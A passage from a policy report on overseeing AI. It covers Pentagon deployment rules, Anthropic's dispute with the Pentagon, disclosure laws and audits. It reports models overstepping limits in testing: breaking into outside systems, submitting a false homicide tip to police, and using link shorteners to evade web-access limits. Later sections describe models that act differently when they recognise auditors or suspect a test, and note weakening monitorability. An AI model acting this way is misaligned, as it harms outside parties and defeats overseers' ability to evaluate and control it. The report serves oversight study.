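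The department's metrics may matter as much as its rules on what is permitted. Officials must report monthly on how fast priority projects deploy AI. One of these projects covers agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Tying budgets to use gives officials much the same reason to hurry as a product manager whose bonus depends on a launch. The strategy does not require a separate count of accidents.

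Deploying AI slowly has risks too. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, has emphasised that the department used too little AI in the past. Soldiers with outdated software may make worse decisions, and a new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces. But 30 days is little time to find out whether it is, especially if the military connects the model to classified data and tools that its developer has never tested it with.

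### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a timeline drawn from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

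A military has good reason to object to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its product will support. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A contract that allows any lawful use leaves lawmakers to set the limits, and US law had no general ban on autonomous weapons when the dispute began.

As a buyer, the department could have let the contract end and found another supplier. The designation went further by restricting defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The power Hegseth was using is meant to protect the government from risky suppliers, but he was using it against a company that had refused his terms.

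The courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth could legally blacklist Anthropic. He had issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations.

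On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

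Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The loss is stronger evidence that Anthropic refused on principle than a public statement would be, but it also shows other developers what refusing may cost. If they conclude that they cannot afford to refuse, the government will lose one of the few outside checks on how it uses AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

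Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Language models could still influence those decisions by shaping the assessments and options that leaders see.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, posing every version of each scenario five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a commander who asked twice might have received very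 different advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's win rate from zero to 75% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 100% to 33%. Tests without deadlines could therefore mislead a military that plans to use a model in an emergency.

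Neither experiment reproduces a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues made the models choose from a fixed list and did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne's models played a game that one side would win. The results of both experiments may not apply to models released since. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, a new model could reach commanders before researchers could repeat either experiment with it.

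### When governments hold AI back

Governments do sometimes ask developers to slow down. The administration that issued Hegseth's strategy in January 2026 asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 in June and later negotiated the White House accord on safety audits. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it.

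While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but did not announce a pause.

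The reported request suggests that security officials will sometimes put caution ahead of a national lead in AI research. Their motive is harder to judge, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. Secrecy would give defenders time to replace weak cryptography, but it could also give the NSA time to exploit it. The agency's history is a reason for suspicion, because news organisations reported in 2013, based on leaked documents, that it had worked to weaken a public encryption standard. The US standards agency later withdrew the algorithm.

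The GPT-5.6 request also arose from security concerns, so these cases are poor evidence that a government would ask for a delay to protect hospital patients or job applicants.

### Who can check the government

In the United States, Congress has the broadest powers to check the military's use of AI. Its committees can demand classified briefings and cut funding, and Congress can pass laws with testing requirements that Hegseth's board cannot waive. But many members also fear losing to China, and they depend on the department for much of what they know. In 1983, Congress created an independent office to oversee realistic tests of new weapons and report back on the results. Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025, saying this would remove duplication and save money.

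Inspectors general work inside departments and can read classified records and question staff, so they are well placed to discover that a commander fielded a model over testers' objections. But the executive branch can remove them or block their work. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, and the law lets the defense secretary block that inspector general's investigations on national security grounds if Congress receives notice.

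The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, does not answer to the departments it examines. In 2023 it found that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. But it can only recommend changes, and if an audit takes a year, the military may have already replaced the models it covers.

Courts can order a department to stop, but only after someone sues. The Anthropic case exposed contract terms, deadlines and some of the department's reasoning because a rich company knew how the government had harmed it. People under secret surveillance rarely know this. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was sufficiently likely to intercept their communications.

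An overseer with a security clearance might do best to start with the records of Hegseth's waiver board. They could show which requirement an official wanted to drop, what reason the official gave and whether testers objected. The strategy does not require the board to publish these records.

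## What disclosure rules show overseers and what they leave out

The companies that train the most powerful models have less freedom than the Pentagon to withhold records. California's SB 53 has applied to them since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Officials have been able to fine them under the European Union's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Older securities and election laws also give outsiders some records.

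### Three laws for the largest developers

SB 53 covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

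The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaped control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time would fall outside this definition. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which includes most of the activity planned in Hegseth's strategy.

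The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act copies most of these provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, treats the two states' frameworks and reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A bigger difference is that New York is creating an office that can add reporting requirements later.

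The EU's threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
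|---|---|---|---|
| The public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same, plus a list of large developers that have filed with the state | Summary of training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report where these help to reduce risk |
| Officials also get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus the developer's main owners | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documents on request |
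| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes. An EU fine based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue could reach $390 million. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* also applies penalties only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

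Both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a company a reason to promise less or write vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. The group had compared the framework with OpenAI's published account of the model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. The published documents were enough for an outsider to spot a possible breach, but not to settle whether one had occurred.

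### Models that stay inside the company

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a report on it. A few months before the law was enacted, *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most, "deployment" could be read to include internal use. SB 53's definition does not allow that reading.

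California has separate rules for internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

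These summaries are exempt from public records laws, so officials get information that the public cannot obtain, but they may get it late. If a developer began using a model internally the day after sending a summary, nearly three months could pass before the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed that developers share a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. Developers also don't have to list in the summary what the model is allowed to do, such as whether it can launch training runs without approval.

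### Europe's first enforcement test

The EU's rules on internal work are about to get their first serious test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

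Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment. The act partly supports this argument, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the lawyers are right, the EU's disclosure duties are weakest during testing.

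### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

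A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report until someone was hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise this dependence on confirmed harm because a developer often cannot see what happens after its weights are stolen. They quote the definition in the law's whistleblower chapter, which also counts thefts that damage property, but the definition that governs incident reports does not.

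The attack on Hugging Face shows how unclear it can be whether an incident must be reported. No injuries have come to light, so under California's law the attack would probably have to be reported only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had done both. The attack falls more clearly under the EU's code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves a model.

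Gomez and colleagues also looked at harms that build up slowly. They drew up their own criteria for when an incident needs international attention and applied them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms such as the sexual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Each image might look like a moderate harm, and both SB 53 and the EU act assess incidents one at a time. EU rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

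For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Ten cases can reveal gaps in a definition but cannot show how many incidents will fall outside the laws. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, and New York's a year later. Both summaries will combine the incidents and omit company names.

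### From a false police tip to a public report

One minor incident shows how much can happen before any reporting deadline applies. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

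Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed the three earlier break-ins. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It blamed the break-ins on a test environment left connected to the internet through a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The review would probably have missed the police tip, because the tip came from a different kind of exercise.

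Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasised that the company had not informed the police for months. But Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip itself, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. If so, at most 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notice, and the larger failure was in monitoring.

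No incident law required Anthropic to report the tip, because it hurt nobody and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Even for a more serious incident, California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers it, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe it happened. Neither law sets a deadline for noticing incidents, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer to report.

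Anthropic published its account on 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It grouped the cases into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web access

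Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It had briefed the White House on the cases involving US government agencies and notified each agency. It also stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding this information makes it hard for outsiders to check how small the impact was. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police searched their own records and issued a statement.

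An investigator would also want to know why Anthropic let models act on live websites. Building realistic copies of the sites takes time and money, so a deadline or a tight budget may have played a part, or the testers may have thought the risk was low. No disclosure law would have required Anthropic to explain. The company still told the public far more than the law required. Its disclosure led to headlines about furious police, which a competitor would have avoided by never searching its logs.

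### What investors and voters can look up

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose much more about their finances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to describe their main risks, large commitments, important contracts, top executives' pay and any holder of more than 5% of their shares. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's computing commitments this way. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially. A US company that raises money privately can keep nearly all of this information from the public.

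New York will fill a small part of the gap by requiring large, privately held developers to give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, or has in the past five years. Publicly traded developers will have to name only holders of 50% or more, presumably because SEC rules already cover the rest.

Securities law protects investors, so it requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. In the release example, there was only a 1% risk of a $50 billion accident, and the firm would bear $5 billion of the loss. That is less than 0.3% of the value of a company worth as much as Anthropic was after its first day of trading. The firm's lawyers could reasonably decide that investors didn't need to hear about that launch. The other $45 billion would fall on people whom securities law was not written to protect.

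The rules on pay have a similar limit. A listed company must report how it pays a handful of top executives. It must describe pay policies for other staff only if those policies create risks reasonably likely to do the company serious harm, so it will rarely have to disclose a product manager's bonus for a launch.

Overseers can use lobbying reports to see which rules a company is trying to influence. In the United States, companies must report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which bills they lobbied on, and which agencies they lobbied, but they don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

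Election spending is larger and only partly visible. Super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, must name their donors. One of them, Leading the Future, opposes most state regulation of AI and has received large sums from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. In November 2025 it announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a politically active nonprofit that favours regulation. Such nonprofits can generally keep their donors secret, and the public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it.

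### Which pressures leave a record

Disclosure rules might reveal much more about risks and safeguards than about the incentives behind a decision. One way to test this is to check what record would reveal each source of pressure and whether anyone must produce that record.

| Pressure | Record that would reveal it | Does a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch deadlines | Planned and actual dates for tests and launch, with the name of whoever changed them | No. The state laws require only the release date and a summary of results |
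| Bonuses and shares | Pay terms of the people who approve launches | Partly. Listed companies report top executives' pay |
| Computing contracts | Minimum payments and when they fall due | Partly. Listed companies report large commitments and can black out some contract terms |
| Split of resources between safety and capability | Staff, spending and computing time for each | No. Listed companies report total research spending |
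| Government contracts | The contract, its limits on use and any waivers | Partly. The US government lists most unclassified awards, usually without the contract text |
| Political spending | Lobbying reports and lists of donors | Mostly, but many nonprofits can hide their donors |

The laws written for AI fit the hypothesis well. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework and eleven items for the report on a new model, and none of the 21 covers revenue, deadlines or pay. Two of the framework topics relate to the decision to launch: how the company reviews its tests beforehand and how it governs itself internally. Europe's AI Office has broad powers to demand documents, but the topics Virkkunen listed were also about safeguards.

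The EU's code asks signatories to give their risk staff enough resources and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It does not require them to publish pay terms, but an official could ask how a company meets this commitment.

The other exception is SB 53's requirement that companies justify changes to their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, a month after the requirement took effect, and named competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The law may not have prompted this explanation, since Anthropic had explained earlier revisions voluntarily. But a company that weakens its framework must now give a reason publicly, and it could be penalized if that reason is materially misleading.

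Securities law has the opposite gap. It makes listed companies disclose their financial pressures but reveals little about the safety of a particular model, and nobody has to disclose how the two are related. An overseer could compare launch dates with the ends of financial quarters, but would still not know how much time the testers had expected to have.

A rule requiring companies to disclose planned and actual test dates would add little work, since they already keep schedules. Developers could object that rivals would learn their plans, or that managers would stop writing honest ones. Sending the dates confidentially to officials, as developers already do with summaries of internal risk, would address the first objection but not the second.

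### When an accurate report is uninformative

Several groups score developers on what they disclose. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, awards a point for each of 100 kinds of information, from training data to how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged just under 41 points. IBM led with 95. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

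The average had been 58 a year earlier. The researchers had since changed the indicators and added new companies, so not all of the drop reflects greater secrecy. The scores also do not measure safety. IBM is not at the frontier, and may have less to lose by describing its training data than a company whose rivals would copy what it disclosed.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. The panel also considered how each company is governed, which comes a little closer to assessing incentives. But the grades depend on the judges, and the institute's campaigning gives critics a reason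 to distrust its choice of criteria.

A developer can score well on such measures without telling readers much about a particular launch. Suppose developers rush 30% of their launches, and for 95% of rushed launches and all careful ones they truthfully state that they assessed the risks, found them acceptable and involved outside evaluators. A reader who sees this statement should lower the probability that the launch was rushed only from 30% to 29%, because developers can say the same about almost any launch.

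Now suppose that the company must also publish the dates of its tests, and that these show a late cut in 80% of rushed launches but only 10% of careful ones. A reader who saw a cut should raise the probability that the launch was rushed to 77%, and one who saw none should lower it to 9%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a disclosure is useful when careless and careful companies would have to write different things.

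Incident counts are also hard to interpret when a company doesn't say how many test runs it searched. Five incidents may be alarming in a hundred runs but reassuring in a million. Anthropic's July review is easier to interpret than most because the company gave the number of runs. Redactions can hide such details too. Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets or security information if it describes the kind of information it removed, explains why, and keeps the original for five years.

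### Whether developers want rules for their own benefit

Some critics think developers support safety laws out of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". These critics argue that rules cost a large company relatively little but can cripple a small competitor.

Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups because they were among its most important customers. The law largely supports his claim about smaller companies. If they train a frontier model, they have to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework or risk summaries.

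SB 53 could still benefit Anthropic in other ways, even if the company sincerely believes in the law. *Introducing SB53.info*, a guide written before the law passed, noted that most frontier developers had already published safety policies and would not have to do anything qualitatively new. Complying would take them little extra work, while a less careful rival could be forced to catch up. The law also stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

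The charge also doesn't easily explain why large developers disagree about safety rules. If they simply protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund a group that fights the rules. Perhaps he expects stricter laws to follow, or OpenAI and Anthropic expect the same rules to affect them differently.

The changes legislators made to the bills are better evidence of what each side gained than anyone's stated motives. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. In California, sponsors narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers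 the law covers. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so California has no routine outside check on whether the published reports are true.

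## What an outside audit can establish

In an audit, an outside party checks a company's claims and practices using information the public cannot see. An audit could test whether the reports developers publish under laws such as SB 53 are true. Whether it could also expose incentives depends on what the auditor examines, because a company can give outsiders access to its models without letting them examine its decisions.

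### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a system can do and how it behaves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini under unusually strict conditions. Google did not see the questions, and AVERI graded the answers alone, without seeing the model's weights. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score. This method stops a developer from preparing its model for known questions, but it cannot show why the developer launched on a particular date.

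In the release example, the model would get the same score whether the executive granted or refused the testers' three months. An outsider has to examine the company's schedules and records and talk to its staff to learn of the refusal.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the whole company for a broader reason. They list four ways in which an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about its developer:

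- The auditor examines a well-behaved public product and misses an internal model with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Safe parts form an unsafe whole, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat helps a program that splits the task into steps.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

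The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the first of these errors. It allegedly came from experimental models, so even a flawless test of ChatGPT would have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to learn what incentives people had when they wrote a company's documents, since this helps auditors decide how far to trust the documents.

Brundage works at AVERI, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies. They would gain from more demand for audits, though they openly acknowledge that today's audits can prove little.

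### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the two lowest levels, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss deliberate deception.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some documents, a few key staff | Most of the company's statements | Already in use |
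| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, decision records, computing allocations, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
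| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates are loose, but even if the true costs are several times higher, money is not the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.5% of what the firm in the release example stood to gain by launching early.

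Time is a bigger problem. A second-level audit takes months, about as long as the extra testing the firm refused. If the auditor started only when the model was ready, the firm would launch before the audit ended.

The second level also depends on sampling. Suppose a company makes 40 release decisions in a year and rushes four of them. An auditor who examines five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four.

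Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes. They propose that each finding list its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine launches and incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor the fastest changes continuously.

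Findings about a past decision last longer than findings about a company's current staff or process. If an executive overruled the testers in June, that will still be true in December, even if the company has since replaced the executive and changed its process.

### Auditing the release decision

Suppose that the firm in the release example launched its model on 30 June, and that a second-level auditor arrives in July. The auditor might find the following (all of it invented):

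| Record | Finding | Does it reveal pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and dates | Six of nine planned tests ran. The last ended on 20 June, though the plan allowed until late September | By inference |
| Versions of the risk assessment | A draft of 10 June put the added risk of an accident at 0.5% to 3% and recommended three more months. In the final version, of 24 June, the risk is "low" and the recommendation is gone | By inference |
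| Computing logs | On 12 June someone moved machines from safety testing to training the next model | By inference |
| Meeting records | On 17 June an executive refused the testers' request because a rival would launch in July | Directly |
| Bonus terms | The product manager would receive $300,000 for a launch by 30 June | They reveal a motive, but not its effect |
| Interviews | The head of testing says the product manager told her to remove the risk range. He says she agreed it was unreliable | Directly, but the witnesses disagree |
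| Final approval | The chief executive signed on 26 June after reading only the final risk assessment | No, but it reveals who knew what |

The auditor would start with the tests, because everything else depends on what the firm knew. The missing tests alone prove little, since the testers may have found a faster method. The auditor can rerun a sample of the six completed tests and use the computing logs to check that all six took place.

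The logs also show that the machines were reassigned five days before the meeting where more testing was refused. This suggests that someone had already decided, but an automatic scheduler might have reassigned the machines because they were idle. The auditor therefore needs to find out who or what made the change.

The new wording in the risk assessment would be reasonable if a test completed between the two versions had shown that the accident was unlikely. Suppose the only such test concerned a different danger. The conclusion then changed without new evidence, and the document's history shows that the product manager made the edit. Together, these facts are a strong sign of pressure, though he may have sincerely thought the range was guesswork.

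The minutes are the clearest evidence because they record a reason someone gave at the time. Many companies would have written only "timeline discussed". The auditor would then depend on interviews, and would do best to interview each witness separately before showing them any documents.

The bonus is harder to interpret. The auditor could check whether managers with launch bonuses edit risk assessments more often than other managers, but a company with a handful of launches a year has too few for a reliable comparison. The auditor might not see the bonus terms either, because the access that Brundage and colleagues list for the second level does not specifically include pay.

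The process failed to get the testers' range to the chief executive before she signed the approval, so the firm took a risk that she had not knowingly accepted. If she had read the earlier draft and signed anyway, the auditor would have found a deliberate choice instead.

An auditor could sign a report stating that the firm cut its planned tests, that an executive cited a rival's launch when refusing more time, and that the final approver did not see the testers' estimate. The evidence would not establish that the bonus caused the edit, or that the firm would have waited without a rival. It could show that the testers believed the risk was 1%, but not that they were right.

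At the third level, the auditor would already be there in June, with authority to examine any decision and access to staff messages about safety. The messages might settle the dispute over the edit. More importantly, the auditor could tell the board about the missing range before the launch.

The fourth level mainly protects against forgery, such as a backdated risk assessment or a training run that the firm left out of its logs. Its technical tools can establish what the computers did. They are much less useful for establishing why people did something, since an executive who gives the real reason only in conversation leaves no record of it.

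### When a model recognises its examiner

Auditors still need to test models, which may behave differently when they recognise an examiner. In August 2026, *User awareness in frontier models* reported experiments on this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

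With the AI figures, Claude reported less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would, by an average of 1.4 percentage points compared with ordinary users. It also graded answers slightly more harshly and reasoned more often. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's reported confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

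The pattern extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell than when the user was an ordinary person, a statistically significant difference for 16. Zhong and colleagues did not find the behaviour obviously harmful, and much of what they measured was the models' statements about themselves. But AI safety researchers, the people most likely to audit models, were only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest effects. An auditor could partly avoid the problem by testing through accounts with ordinary names.

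Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal the effect. The user's identity came up in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning records but in under 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models, even though these models' behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

Models can also suspect that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed four models in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

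The researchers worked hard to make their simulation realistic, and on ordinary coding tasks the best model could tell it from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise because the stakes were unusually high, so realistic staging is least effective for the dangers an auditor most needs to test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when confident it would escape detection.

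Later models were more suspicious. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to map how AI might become harder to audit. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than expected.

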